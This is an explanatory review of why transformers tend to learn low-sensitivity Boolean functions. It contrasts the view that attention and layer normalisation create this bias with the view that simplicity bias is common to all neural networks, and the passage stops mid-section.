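# The bias of transformers towards simple, low-sensitivity functions

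## Sensitivity and how a transformer reads its input

A transformer is a neural network that turns a sequence of tokens, such as words or single bits, into an output by repeatedly mixing information between positions in the sequence. Most large language models are transformers. Training adjusts the network's parameters until its outputs match a set of examples, but usually many functions fit those examples and differ on other inputs. A learner's inductive bias is whatever leads it to one of these functions rather than another. Transformers tend to learn functions whose output stays the same when a single token changes. Describing this bias means finding out which of the fitting functions a transformer learns and which differences between inputs do not affect that function's output.

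There are 1,024 strings of ten bits, and so 2^1024 ways to assign each one a yes or a no. Fixing the answers on 128 of the strings still leaves 2^896 possible functions. In *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, Hahn and Rofin (2024) drew a random function on ten bits, trained a small transformer on 128, 256 or 512 of its values, and used the trained network to label all 1,024 strings. The functions the transformers learned responded to fewer single-bit changes than the random functions that supplied the labels, and the effect was stronger with fewer training strings. Random labels contain no pattern that would favour a less sensitive function, so the bias must come from the network or from the way it learns.

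### Counting the flips that matter

Let f be a function that gives a yes-or-no answer for each string of n bits. The sensitivity of f at a string x is the number of bits in x that each change the answer when flipped on their own. The average sensitivity of f is the mean of this number over all 2^n strings. It ranges from 0, for a constant function, to n.

Dividing the average sensitivity by the string length n gives the normalised sensitivity, which is the probability that flipping a random bit of a random string changes the function's answer. A function picked at random from all possible ones has a normalised sensitivity near 1/2, because its answers on two strings that differ in one bit are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1. This value is a useful benchmark for judging whether a function's sensitivity is low.

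Hahn and Rofin write both bits and answers as −1 and +1, a convention from the textbook *Analysis of Boolean Functions* by O'Donnell (2021). In that notation the sensitivity is

s(x, f) = 1/4 · Σᵢ |f(x) − f(x⊕i)|²

where x⊕i stands for x with bit i flipped. A flip that changes the answer moves it by 2, the square of 2 is 4, and the factor 1/4 turns this back into a count of one. Some papers use 0 and 1 for the answers and drop the factor, as Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, do. For yes-or-no functions the numbers agree. The squared form also covers functions with real-valued outputs, which matters because a transformer produces a real-valued score before anyone rounds it to a yes or a no. The plain average of n bits, for instance, moves by only 2/n at each flip and has average sensitivity 1/n.

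Three functions recur in the literature. PARITY tests whether the number of ones is even, MAJORITY tests whether ones outnumber zeros, and FIRST returns the first bit. For three-bit inputs, there are few enough sensitivities to list in full.

| Ones in the string | Number of such strings | PARITY | MAJORITY | FIRST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
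| 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Average over all 8 strings | | 3 | 1.5 | 1 |

For MAJORITY, the string 110 has sensitivity 2, because flipping either 1 leaves more zeros than ones and changes the answer, while flipping the 0 gives 111 and doesn't. Six of the eight strings have sensitivity 2, and 000 and 111 have sensitivity 0, so the average is 12/8 = 1.5. The eight strings can also be drawn as the corners of a cube, whose twelve edges join strings one flip apart. PARITY changes its answer along all twelve edges, MAJORITY along six and FIRST along four, which gives the normalised values 1, 1/2 and 1/3.

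At three bits, MAJORITY is exactly as sensitive as a typical random function, but the two diverge as inputs get longer. The average sensitivity of PARITY is n and that of FIRST stays at 1, while MAJORITY's grows like the square root of n (about 0.8√n, by O'Donnell's formula). The square root arises because a flip can change MAJORITY's answer only when ones and zeros nearly balance. About 16 per cent of 101-bit strings are split 51 to 50. Each of those has 51 flips that change the answer, so the average sensitivity is about 8 out of a possible 101, compared with around 50 for a random function. Claims about "sensitive functions" are nearly always about this growth, so very short examples can mislead.

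A sparse function depends on only k of the n bits, and FIRST is the simplest case. The average sensitivity of a sparse function is at most k, however long the string, and it is exactly k for the parity of k bits.

### Functions as sums of products

Average sensitivity has a second reading, in terms of algebra. Write a one as −1 and a zero as +1. PARITY is then simply the product of all the bits, which equals +1 exactly when an even number of them are −1, and FIRST is x₁. MAJORITY returns whichever value occurs more often, and on three bits it is

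MAJORITY(x₁, x₂, x₃) = 1/2 (x₁ + x₂ + x₃) − 1/2 x₁x₂x₃.

For the input (+1, +1, −1), the first part gives 1/2 and the second adds another 1/2, for the correct total of +1. Every function on bit strings has exactly one expansion as a sum of products of distinct bits, each multiplied by a coefficient. The degree of the function is the number of bits in the largest product with a nonzero coefficient. FIRST has degree 1, while three-bit PARITY and three-bit MAJORITY both have degree 3.

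Flipping bit i reverses the sign of every product in the expansion that contains xᵢ and leaves the other products alone. Half the difference between f(x) and f(x⊕i) is therefore the sum of the terms that contain xᵢ. Squaring this sum and averaging it over all strings gives the sum of the squared coefficients of those terms, because different products are uncorrelated on random bits and the cross terms vanish. Adding up over all the bits counts each product once for every bit in it, so the average sensitivity equals the sum, over all products, of the squared coefficient times the number of bits in the product.

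For three-bit MAJORITY, each of the four coefficients has square 1/4. The three single bits contribute 3 × 1/4 × 1 and the triple product contributes 1/4 × 3, so the total is again 1.5. PARITY has only one product, with coefficient 1 and size 3, so its total is 1 × 3 = 3.

For a yes-or-no function the squared coefficients always sum to 1. Average sensitivity is therefore a weighted average of product sizes, and it can never exceed the degree, though it may fall well below it. MAJORITY and PARITY have the same degree at three bits, but most of the weight in MAJORITY sits on single bits. A bias towards low degree and a bias towards low average sensitivity are for this reason close relatives without being the same thing. (The same squared coefficients also determine noise stability, which measures how well the answer survives random errors in many bits at once.)

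### The parts of a transformer that matter here

A transformer first gives each position in the string a vector, which is a list of numbers. This vector is the sum of a token vector, which depends on the symbol at that position, and a position vector, which depends on where the position is in the string. Of these input vectors, flipping a bit changes only the one at that bit's position, by replacing its token vector.

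Attention moves information between positions. For each position, an attention head computes a score for every position it can draw on. Softmax exponentiates these scores and divides each result by their sum, so the resulting weights are positive and sum to one. The head then applies a linear transformation to the vectors at those positions and returns their weighted average. Each position can draw on the whole string in the encoders common in bit-string experiments, but only on itself and earlier positions in most language models, which use causal attention.

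Chiang and Cholak (2022) point out in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* that a head with equal weights can output only the share of ones, k/n, and not their number, k, because it averages over its input. The share is enough for MAJORITY, since the network only has to compare it with one half. For PARITY, the network must give opposite answers for k/n and (k+1)/n at every k, and the gap between the two shrinks as the string grows. Softmax also dilutes unequal weights as the string grows, which limits how much they help. If the first position has a score 5 higher than all the others, it receives 94 per cent of the weight among 10 positions but only 13 per cent among 1,000.

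After attention, a residual connection adds the position's earlier vector back to the average, and a small feedforward network then processes each position separately. The residual connection preserves a flipped bit at full strength at its own position, but the flip reaches other positions only through the average, which dilutes it. Since the network takes its final answer from one position, typically the last or an extra marker token, nearly every bit affects the answer only through this diluted signal.

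Layer normalisation can undo the dilution. It subtracts the mean of a vector's entries from each entry and divides the result by √(variance + ε), where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose a vector has two entries, s and −s, and the answer depends on the sign of s. With ε = 0, the output is (1, −1) or (−1, 1), however close s is to zero. With ε = 0.00001, the value in Chiang and Cholak's experiments, the division can magnify a vector at most about 316 times, so an s of 0.0001 becomes only about 0.03. Software in practice always sets ε above zero, but many theorems set it to zero. This choice determines how far a transformer can amplify the effect of a single flipped bit.

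### Expressible, probable, learnable

Three questions about a function are easy to confuse: whether some setting of a transformer's parameters computes it, whether randomly drawn parameters are likely to compute it, and whether the transformer learns it in training. The answers can differ greatly, as they do for PARITY.

A transformer can compute PARITY. Chiang and Cholak built a two-layer one by hand. The first layer averages the string to obtain k/n, and a feedforward network uses this to mark position k. In the second layer, one head gives more weight to odd positions and another to even ones, and comparing the two shows whether k is odd. The transformer answered correctly on random strings of up to 1,000 bits, but the probability it gave the correct answer fell towards 1/2 as the strings grew. Adding layer normalisation with ε = 0 fixed this. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (Kozachinskiy,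 Steifer and Wałęga, 2026) later proved that two layers are the minimum, because the average sensitivity of any function a one-layer transformer computes grows no faster than √n times a power of log n, which is too slow for PARITY. The paper also gives a four-layer construction that needs no layer normalisation and works with causal attention.

Even this "yes" depends on the standard. Kövér and colleagues require a fixed margin between the scores for yes and no at every string length. Under that rule, a transformer with bounded parameters and ε above zero can compute only constant functions once the strings are long enough.

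The second question is what volume of parameter space a function occupies. Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, explain why this might affect training. If we drew parameters at random and stopped at the first draw that fit the examples, the chance of ending with any one of the functions that fit would depend only on how often random parameters produce it. Real training follows the slope of an error measure instead, so experiments are needed to show how closely its results resemble those of random drawing.

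FIRST shows why the two should not be treated as equivalent. Kövér and colleagues prove, for ε = 0, that the parameters which compute PARITY with a fixed margin on arbitrarily long strings have zero volume, and that the same is true of FIRST, even though its average sensitivity is only 1. Their proof uses the sensitivity profile, which is the number of inputs at each level of sensitivity. On long strings, almost every transformer has some inputs of sensitivity zero, but PARITY and FIRST have none. They call such functions "provably unlearnable", but this is stronger than their result, which concerns only volume in the limit of long strings. In their own experiments, small transformers reliably learn FIRST at moderate lengths.

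Chiang and Cholak tried many training settings and never got a transformer to learn PARITY. When they varied the single parameter that computes k/n in their hand-built solution, the error rose and fell so rapidly that gradient descent would struggle to recover the right value even from close by. Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, trained four-layer transformers on strings of 8 to 256 bits, with up to 65,536 examples. The networks learned MAJORITY but failed to fit even the training data on PARITY, which suggests that the difficulty is in finding suitable parameters, not in a lack of them. Hahn and Rofin, however, report 39 successful runs on PARITY at 25 bits, after discarding the runs that did not converge. The claim that transformers cannot learn PARITY is therefore best read as shorthand for a difficulty that grows with length. Of the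 seven theories of transformer ability that Altabaa and colleagues compare, only the one based on sensitivity addresses learnability; the other six concern what transformers can express.

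## The view that attention and layer normalisation create the bias

According to the architectural explanation, a single input bit has little effect on a transformer's output because it reaches the output mainly through averages over the whole string. Layer normalisation can amplify this effect, but the explanation holds that strong amplification works only in a small and fragile part of parameter space, where random parameters almost never fall and which is hard to reach through training. The evidence consists of theorems about very long strings and experiments on short strings with small transformers, and none of it comes from large language models.

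### One bit among n

Hahn (2019) gave the first general proof of the dilution argument in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*. If every attention score in a network lies between −A and A, the largest weight softmax can give to one position out of n is e^A / (e^A + (n − 1)e^(−A)), which is less than e^(2A)/(n − 1). With A = 1 and 1,001 positions, no position can receive more than 0.74 per cent of the weight.

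Flipping one bit changes the vector at that bit's position by a fixed amount in the first layer, and changes the vector at every other position by only order 1/n. In the second layer, the change at each of the other positions is again a 1/n share of the large change, plus an average of many small changes of order 1/n, so the total is still of order 1/n. Each further layer increases the constant but not the order, so after any fixed number of layers the flip has moved the final vector by at most a constant divided by n.

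Two strings that differ in one bit need opposite answers on PARITY, but their final vectors get closer together as n grows. Hahn therefore concludes that predictions on PARITY approach chance level, as measured by cross-entropy, a loss that penalises low confidence as well as error. A recurrent network, which reads one symbol at a time and updates a stored state, can avoid this problem by storing the parity so far and reversing it at every 1. Changing any bit then reverses the final state.

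The bound is loose, however. With A = 5, the constant e^(2A) is about 22,000, so the bound does not restrict attention weights on strings of a few thousand bits. Hahn points out that for any maximum length, some transformer computes PARITY perfectly up to that length, and only its parameters, heads or layers have to grow with the length. The proof also assumes that no part of the network magnifies small differences without limit, which rules out layer normalisation with ε = 0. The proof applies to FIRST as well as PARITY, because flipping the first bit also changes only one input vector. Transformers learn FIRST easily, so dilution alone predicts more difficulty than transformers actually have with it.

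### Recovering a diluted signal

Without layer normalisation, the hand-built PARITY transformer of Chiang and Cholak always gives the right answer, but its final score can be very close to zero. The score is positive when the number of ones is odd and negative when it is even. For an even number of positions n, its size is 2 tanh(c)/n², where c sets how strongly the two second-layer heads favour odd or even positions. With c = 1 and n = 1,000, the size is about 0.0000015, and the network gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5000004.

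Chiang and Cholak fix this by adding a layer that sets every entry of the final vector to zero except the score s and its negative, −s. Layer normalisation with ε = 0 then scales the score back up to full size. They prove that the same method can make any transformer that already answers correctly arbitrarily confident.

With ε = 0.00001 the gain is smaller. One normalisation multiplies the score by at most 316, to about 0.0005. If the vector holds only s and −s, a second normalisation raises it to about 0.15 and a third to nearly 1. A few layers could therefore undo the dilution for PARITY at 1,000 bits, even with the ε that Chiang and Cholak use in training, so dilution can't be the whole reason why training fails on much shorter strings.

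### What amplification costs

Hahn and Rofin work out what a network needs in order to amplify like this. Their measure is the layer-norm blowup: for each layer, take the largest factor by which normalisation multiplies the vector at any position, add 1 for technical reasons, and multiply the results over all layers. For a transformer with H heads per layer that computes a function f, they prove that

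C · E[Blowup(x)²] ≥ as(f)/√(n log n) − H/n

where as(f) is the average sensitivity of f, E is the average over all strings of n bits, and C is a number that grows with the size of the parameters. A highly sensitive function thus requires large parameters, a large blowup, or some of each.

For PARITY, the right-hand side is close to √(n/log n), which is 4.7 at 100 bits and 33 at 10,000, so the blowup must keep growing with length if C stays fixed. For FIRST and MAJORITY, the right-hand side shrinks towards zero, so the inequality places no constraint on the network on average. However, when a MAJORITY input has almost equal numbers of ones and zeros, about half of the bits can change the answer, and a string-by-string version of the inequality requires a blowup of roughly n^(1/4).

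C improves on Hahn's bound by leaving out the attention scores of the first layer. Those scores can be arbitrarily large because the positions share a fixed total of attention. Suppose a head gives far more attention to ones than to zeros, and the positions are ranked by how much attention a one there would receive. In a random string, about half of the positions ranked above the q-th hold a one. Each of these receives at least as much attention as the q-th position, whose weight is therefore at most about 4/q. Summing 1/q over all positions gives log n. A head can make the output depend entirely on one bit, as FIRST requires, but on nearly all strings it cannot give all n bits a large influence at once. The exceptions are strings such as the all-zeros string, where any bit changed to a one would receive all of the head's attention.

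The inequality puts almost no numerical constraint on real networks, though, because C contains the exponential of four times the vector width times a measure of the size of the attention matrices in the later layers. With width 128 and a total size of 1, that factor alone is e^512, or about 10^222, and no feasible string length makes √(n/log n) comparable to it. To test whether parameter size and blowup trade off as the formula suggests, Hahn and Rofin trained networks with various learning rates and amounts of weight decay, which steadily pushes parameters towards smaller values. For every function they tried, networks with smaller parameters had a larger blowup. At five bits PARITY behaved like the other functions, but from ten bits upwards it needed larger parameters than the others for the same blowup, and the parameter size it needed grew with length.

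PARITY supports the focus on sensitivity over program complexity, because transformers struggle to learn it even though a short program can compute it using majority votes and comparisons of position, which they learn easily. A string has an odd number of ones exactly when, for most of its ones, more than half of all the ones have appeared by that point. With three ones, this holds at the second and third, which is two out of three; with four, it holds at the third and fourth, which is only half. PARITY is therefore one majority vote nested inside another. Hahn and Rofin observe that each vote contributes a sensitivity of about √n and that the product of the two is n.

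### Why sensitive solutions are fragile

Layer normalisation magnifies a vector strongly only when the vector's entries are nearly equal. With ε = 0 again, if the vector is (s, −s) and s is 0.000001 for one string and −0.000001 for its neighbour, normalisation gives the two strings opposite outputs. If a slight change in one of the network's bias parameters then adds 0.001 to the first entry and subtracts 0.001 from the second, both strings produce the same output, (1, −1).

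Hahn and Rofin's second theorem generalises this. It concerns sharpness, which they define as the average squared change in the output when the parameters move a small distance in a random direction. If the width of the vectors exceeds twelve times the number of layers, the sharpness for a yes-or-no function f on long strings is at least as(f)/n, minus a correction that shrinks exponentially with width. This holds for parameter changes of any size, however small, provided that the strings are long enough.

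For PARITY, the bound approaches 1. A network that outputs 0 for every string also has a squared error of 1 when answers are written as −1 and +1, so a tiny disturbance is enough to make a network that computes PARITY no more accurate than this constant output. For functions whose average sensitivity grows more slowly than n, the bound tends to zero and does not imply a similar loss of accuracy.

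The proof follows the example above. A random change to the biases shifts the vectors that enter each normalisation, and in high dimensions the shifted vectors are very unlikely to fall in the tiny region where the blowup is large. Without a large blowup, the first inequality implies that the disturbed network has low average sensitivity. Such a function puts most of its weight on products of a few bits, whereas PARITY is the product of all n bits, so the two must disagree on many strings.

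A PARITY solution that is correct at every length must therefore be exact, because even a slight deviation causes failures once the strings are long enough. The bound also holds, on average over random training sets, when one measures sharpness on the training strings alone. So a flat (low-sharpness) solution must have limited sensitivity on new strings too, even if no two training strings are one flip apart.

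This result implies a bias in what transformers learn only if training favours flat solutions. Hahn and Rofin cite evidence that gradient descent tends to do so, but their theorem describes the loss landscape, not the path training takes through it. The theorem also covers only encoders with a single output. LLaMA 7B, a language model with width 4,096 and 32 layers, easily meets the condition on width, but the proof doesn't cover its causal attention. Separately, *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (2026) argues that average sensitivity extends poorly to real-valued outputs and fits the behaviour of large language models badly.

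### Sharpness in trained networks

To test the prediction, Hahn and Rofin trained two-layer transformers of width 128 on PARITY, MAJORITY, FIRST and MEAN, which returns the average of the bits. They trained ten randomly initialised models for each function at each input length from 4 to 30, and measured sharpness by adding random noise to the trained parameters.

| Function | Average sensitivity | Lower bound on sharpness for very long strings | Measured rise in sharpness per extra bit |
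|---|---|---|---|
| PARITY | n | about 1 | 0.050 |
| MAJORITY | about 0.8√n | 0 | 0.0018 |
| FIRST | 1 | 0 | 0.00006 |
| MEAN | 1/n | 0 | no detectable rise |

Sharpness rises substantially only for PARITY, where it is already close to 1 at about 30 bits. The rises for MAJORITY and FIRST are statistically detectable but about 28 and 800 times smaller than PARITY's, respectively.

The rise in sharpness for MAJORITY is probably real, since a lower bound of zero does not mean that MAJORITY solutions are flat. If a disturbance moved the network's threshold from 50 per cent ones to 50.1 per cent, no answers would change on strings of 101 bits, but about 8 per cent would change on strings of 10,001 bits and nearly half on strings of 1,000,001 bits. This is because the share of ones in a random string tends to be closer to 50 per cent in longer strings. MAJORITY is therefore fragile too, but at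 lengths far beyond those in the experiment. Hahn and Rofin did see its sharpness rise further when they trained much narrower networks on longer strings, at lengths where a comparable PARITY experiment was not feasible.

They also tracked training on 25-bit PARITY. Averaged over the 39 runs that succeeded, sharpness jumped when the loss fell to zero, and the blowup rose slightly but abruptly. Weight decay then shrank the parameters while the blowup grew exponentially, as the trade-off predicts. Sharpness fell somewhat but settled well above its level for less sensitive functions. This is good evidence that when training finds a solution to PARITY, the solution is sharp. It is weaker evidence about why other runs fail, since the averages exclude them.

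The experiment most closely linked to generalisation used the random ten-bit functions. Transformers trained on some of the strings had filled in the rest, producing functions less sensitive than the originals. Hahn and Rofin trained new transformers on all 1,024 strings of each original and filled-in function, then compared the sharpness of the solutions. Averaged over ten random functions, with ten training sets for each function and size, the filled-in functions had flatter solutions, even when sharpness was measured only on the original training strings. This agrees with the theory, but the theorem guarantees nothing at ten bits, and some other cause could produce both the low sensitivity and the flatness.

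### How random parameters behave on long strings

A function can have low average sensitivity and still be sensitive at every single string, as FIRST is. Kövér and colleagues therefore work with the whole sensitivity profile, and ask what it looks like when the parameters are random. For width d and L layers, with ε = 0 and parameters drawn uniformly from a bounded set, they prove that with probability 1 the transformer has at least

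n^((d−1)/(2L) − 5)

strings of sensitivity zero at every sufficiently large length n. A version of the theorem holds for certain Gaussian distributions too.

The proof fixes one string before the parameters are drawn. A large blowup on that string or on one of its n neighbours requires some vector to have almost equal entries just before normalisation, and the parameter settings that cause this fill very little volume. For all other settings, the blowup grows too slowly to offset the 1/n dilution, so the effect of each flip on the final score tends to zero. To change the answer, the score must change by at least twice the fixed margin between yes and no, so the string has sensitivity zero once the effect of every flip is smaller than that. Kövér and colleagues then add up the probabilities of failure over many strings and over all lengths. The sum is finite, so by the Borel–Cantelli lemma,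 failures occur at only finitely many lengths.

The prevalence of insensitive functions does not fully explain this. In a random Boolean function, a given string has sensitivity zero with probability 2^(−n), because all n neighbours must share its answer. With 2^n strings, the expected number of such strings is one, and the chance of having at least one is about 0.63. That probability is only modestly below 1, but an average of one string is far smaller than a number that grows as a high power of n.

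Simulations show an even stronger skew. Kövér and colleagues initialised 500 transformers with two to six layers under each of four random schemes, and sampled strings of 100 bits. Nearly all the strings had sensitivity at or near zero, which suggests that the true count grows exponentially with length. But these networks had a small positive ε, so the simulations illustrate the bias without testing the theorem for ε = 0.

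### Why transformers can still learn FIRST

The theorem rules out FIRST on long strings, yet every transformer that Kövér and colleagues trained on FIRST with 100-bit strings learned it perfectly. The two results are compatible because they hold different things fixed.

The theorem fixes a bounded set of parameters and then lets the length n grow. Attention scores are therefore bounded, and the weight on the first position falls in proportion to 1/n. In training, the length is given first, and the scores can grow as large as that length requires. Chiang and Cholak analyse a simple one-layer network for FIRST in which the first position's score exceeds the others by c. The network is correct on every string of length n when c is greater than log(n − 1). This threshold is 4.6 for 100 positions, 6.9 for 1,000 and 13.8 for a million, so ordinary parameters are enough for any length used in practice.

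The ceiling shows when test inputs are longer than training inputs. Chiang and Cholak trained transformers on FIRST with short strings and tested them on strings of 1,000 bits. Those trained on 10-bit strings did hardly better than guessing. When all attention scores were multiplied by log n, networks trained on strings of 10, 30, 100 or 300 bits all reached perfect accuracy on the 1,000-bit strings. The same change helped a small English-to-Vietnamese translation model that was trained on sentences of up to 20 tokens and tested on longer ones. Its BLEU score, which measures overlap with reference translations, rose from 11.4 to 12.4. The change made no significant difference when training and test sentences were similar in length.

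Scaling of this kind is now common in language models built for long inputs. *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) lists several methods that multiply scores by log n, including the one in the Qwen models, and one, YaRN, that multiplies them by (log n)². It proves, in a simplified model of attention, that log n is the critical rate. Attention spreads out almost evenly if the scaling factor grows more slowly than this, and each token attends only to itself if it grows faster. *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention* (Hayase and Karakida, 2026) shows that the critical rate can range from √(log n) to (log n)², depending on how many positions score close to the highest. The rate is also specific to softmax. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) studies a replacement, α-entmax,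 that can give irrelevant positions a weight of exactly zero. The gap in scores that α-entmax needs to stay focused on a few tokens does not depend on length.

None of this should help with PARITY, because growing scores let a head pick out a few positions from many, and PARITY depends on every position. Hahn and Rofin's constant C does not depend on the first-layer scores, so their bound on sharpness holds even if those scores grow with log n. Their result therefore separates the two functions, as experiments do, whereas Kövér and colleagues' theorem excludes both.

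### How long the strings must be

The theorem holds only for "sufficiently large" n, which for a transformer with width 768 and 12 layers means at least about 208, whatever the parameters. The guaranteed number of insensitive strings is about n^27, and for shorter inputs this exceeds 2^n, the total number of strings. At 512 bits, the theorem guarantees about 2^243 insensitive strings out of 2^512, which is enough to exclude FIRST but is a tiny share of the total. The true threshold could be far higher, because it depends on constants that grow exponentially with the size of the attention matrices, much like Hahn and Rofin's C. The theorem guarantees nothing for networks that are too narrow, such as the smallest ones in the paper's experiments, whose width of 16 makes the exponent negative.

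The result for ε above zero, that only constant functions remain possible on long strings, is just as remote from practice. Its proof caps the blowup at (1 + 1/√ε)^L, which is about 10^30 for ε = 0.00001 and 12 layers. Dilution by 1/n is certain to outweigh a blowup that large only on strings too long for any computer to process.

Kövér and colleagues extend their result from random parameters to trained models by analogy with Bayesian inference, where a set of parameters with zero prior probability also has zero posterior probability. They acknowledge that training is not exactly Bayesian, and appeal to other theoretical work linking how well a network generalises to the volume of parameters that compute the target function. Their experiments fit this picture loosely. At 100 bits, trained networks reproduced the profiles of FIRST and MAJORITY, while those trained on PARITY gained some strings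 of higher sensitivity but never reproduced PARITY's profile.

Volume in the limit cannot explain that difference, since PARITY and FIRST both have volume zero. Kövér and colleagues conjecture that MAJORITY, which has exponentially many insensitive strings, has positive volume, and they cite the success of training as support. Their proof seems to count against this conjecture. Its first step works for any string chosen in advance, including, at each odd length, a string with one more one than zeros. If the network is wide enough for its depth, almost every parameter setting gives that string sensitivity zero once the string is long enough, but MAJORITY is sensitive to more than half of the string's bits. A network with a threshold of 50.1 per cent, for example, fails in this way. The same reasoning would apply to any function that does not become constant on long strings. The practical difference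 between PARITY and MAJORITY is therefore more likely to come from the length at which small parameter errors begin to matter, which is within about 30 bits for PARITY and only after thousands for MAJORITY.

The mechanism also extends beyond attention. Hahn remarks that the original proof applies to other networks of fixed depth that combine many inputs smoothly, such as convolutional networks that average over positions at the end. Hahn and Rofin speculate that their own theorem reflects a limit on all parallel, differentiable computation of bounded depth. This limit would disappear when the number of steps grows with the input, as it does when a transformer writes out intermediate results.

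## The view that all neural networks share the bias, and comparisons that test it

Many networks without attention also favour simple functions, which the way attention averages its inputs can't explain. According to a rival view, randomly drawn parameters compute simple functions far more often than complex ones in almost any network, and this bias persists through training. Hahn and Rofin's claim that sensitive solutions occupy a small, fragile part of parameter space would then be one case of a general pattern. Both views predict that transformers will favour insensitive functions, so only comparisons with other networks can separate them. These comparisons mostly find transformers less sensitive, but the difference is one of degree. In trained networks it ranges from none on some text tasks to a factor of about 260 between two image classifiers, and it depends on how researchers initialise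 the networks and how closely they match the networks being compared.

### What random parameters compute

A network's parameter-function map assigns each parameter setting the function that the network computes with it. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) studied this map in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, using a network with seven input bits, two hidden layers of 40 units and one output bit. Each hidden unit was a ReLU, which passes on positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. There are 2^128 functions on seven bits, and the network can compute almost all of them. The researchers drew up to ten billion random parameter settings and counted how often each function appeared.

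The r-th most common function had a probability close to 1/(89r), so the most common one accounted for about 1 per cent of the draws. If all functions were equally likely, each would have a probability of about 3 × 10^−39, and probably none would appear twice. A sample of ten billion cannot reveal probabilities much below 10^−10, so the paper's range of 39 orders of magnitude for all the functions is an extrapolation from the 1/(89r) formula.

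Valle Pérez and colleagues measured each function's complexity by writing its 128 answers as a string and computing the string's Lempel–Ziv complexity, which is roughly the number of new patterns that appear as one reads from left to right. Every highly probable function had low complexity. Probability also correlated with the size of the shortest logical formula for the function, and with two measures of how readily the output changes when the input does. The last two correlations link the result to sensitivity, but they do not show which of these related properties random networks are biased towards.

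Their theoretical argument uses a bound from algorithmic information theory:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

where P(f) is the probability that random parameters compute f, K(f) approximates the length of the shortest description of f, and a and b depend on the network but not on f. The bound applies to many simple maps besides neural networks. It does not prove that any particular map is biased, only that a biased map must favour outputs with short descriptions. Because it is an upper bound, it also allows a simple function to be rare. PARITY has a very short description, so one architecture could produce it often and another almost never without violating the bound.

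Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019) prove in *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* that the perceptron, a very simple network, is biased. A perceptron multiplies each input bit by a weight and outputs yes if the sum is positive. If positive and negative weights are equally likely, the number of n-bit strings for which it outputs yes is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 2^n − 1.

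An example with two bits shows why. Each bit is 0 or 1, and the weights have sizes 2 and 1. If both weights are positive, three of the four strings have a positive sum. Weights of 2 and −1 give two such strings, −2 and 1 give one, and −2 and −1 give none. The four sign patterns are equally likely, so each count has probability 1/4. The proof shows that the 2^n sign patterns always give 2^n different counts, whatever the sizes of the weights.

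On seven bits, the perceptron therefore outputs no for every string with probability 1/128, compared with 2^−128 for a function picked uniformly at random. Functions that have the same output on nearly every string also have low sensitivity. If the output is yes for only t strings, every bit flip that changes the output must start or end at one of them, so the normalised sensitivity is at most 2t/2^n. With 8 yeses among 128 strings, it is at most 1/8.

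Mingard and colleagues also prove that in very wide networks the bias towards lopsided functions gets stronger with each added ReLU layer. But lopsidedness cannot explain a preference for FIRST over PARITY, because each outputs 1 on exactly half of all strings. For evenly split functions, the evidence comes from sampling. The most probable evenly split functions that a perceptron computes on seven bits include simple ones, such as the function that returns the last bit, whose outputs are 0101…. This further preference depends on the distribution of the weights, and a perceptron cannot compute PARITY at all.

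### From random parameters to trained networks

The rival view needs a step from random parameters to learned functions, and Bayes' rule supplies an idealised version of it. If a learner draws random parameters until the network fits an error-free training set S, the probability that it ends with function f is

P(f | S) = P(S | f) · P(f) / P(S).

The factor P(S | f) is 1 if f matches every training example and 0 if it doesn't, and P(S) is the total prior probability of all functions that match. For any two functions f and g that fit the data, therefore,

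P(f | S) / P(g | S) = P(f) / P(g).

The data eliminate functions but leave the odds between the survivors unchanged.

For example, four three-bit training strings might have the answer no for 001 and 010 and yes for 101 and 110. FIRST, MAJORITY and PARITY all fit these answers, as do 13 other functions. The prior probabilities in this table are invented.

| Function | Invented prior | Probability after training | Answers on 000, 011, 100, 111 |
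|---|---|---|---|
| FIRST | 0.0200 | 0.5000 | no, no, yes, yes |
| MAJORITY | 0.0100 | 0.2500 | no, yes, no, yes |
| PARITY | 0.0001 | 0.0025 | yes, yes, no, no |
| The 13 others that fit | 0.0099 | 0.2475 | various |

The priors add up to 0.04, so conditioning on the data multiplies each by 25. FIRST is 200 times as probable as PARITY both before and after training, even though the two give different answers for every string outside the training set. Only further data can change this ratio. A fifth example showing that the answer for 000 is yes would rule out FIRST and MAJORITY but not PARITY.

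Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, tested how closely gradient-based training matches this random drawing. They trained a fully connected network a million times to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones. Every run used the same 10,000 training images, began from new random parameters and stopped when the network labelled all of them correctly. They identified each learned function by its labels on 100 test images, which allows 2^100 possible functions.

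They then estimated how often random parameters that fit the data would give each function. Drawing parameters until some fit 10,000 images is not feasible, so they sampled from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that random networks approach as they get wider. In both training and sampling, a few tens of functions made up 90 per cent of the probability, and the two estimates for a function typically agreed to within a factor of ten. The 913 functions that both methods found accounted for 97.7 per cent of the training runs.

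Mingard and colleagues found similar agreement for other optimisers, for convolutional networks (which scan an image with small filters) and for an LSTM (a type of recurrent network). They did not test a transformer, so Bhattamishra and colleagues extrapolate to a new architecture when they rely on this study to draw conclusions about trained transformers from random ones. Mingard and colleagues also compared only functions common enough to appear in a sample, so the agreement is a conjecture for functions that both methods reach extremely rarely, which may include PARITY on long strings.

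### How strong the prior has to be

A network can favour simple functions and generalise well without the first causing the second. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, tested whether the preference for simple functions causes good generalisation by changing the prior while keeping the architecture fixed. They used ten-layer networks on seven-bit inputs, with tanh, an S-shaped function, in place of ReLU, because the preference for simple functions in tanh networks weakens as the initial weights get larger. They varied the standard deviation of the initial weights from 1 to 8, trained the networks on 64 of the 128 possible inputs and tested them on the other 64.

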